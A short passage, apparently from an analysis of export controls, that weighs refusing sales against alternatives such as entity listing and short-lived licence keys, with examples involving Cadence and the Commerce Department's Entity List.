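Refusal is the only one of these measures that keeps knowledge from a customer whose intentions nobody can verify. But many refused customers would have been harmless, and a competitor may take the sale. The vice-president for Asia complained in 2016 that Cadence was losing this customer's business to rivals after it held back hardware over an unpaid bill. Governments can reduce the loss of sales to competitors by naming the customer to every supplier at once, as the Entity List does, but the Commerce Department took more than seven years to add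 CSCC.

A supplier with modest doubts about a customer can reasonably sell it software with short-lived licence keys and watch what the customer does with it. The supplier should refuse to provide source code or long training courses until those doubts are gone, because it cannot take back the code or the training later.
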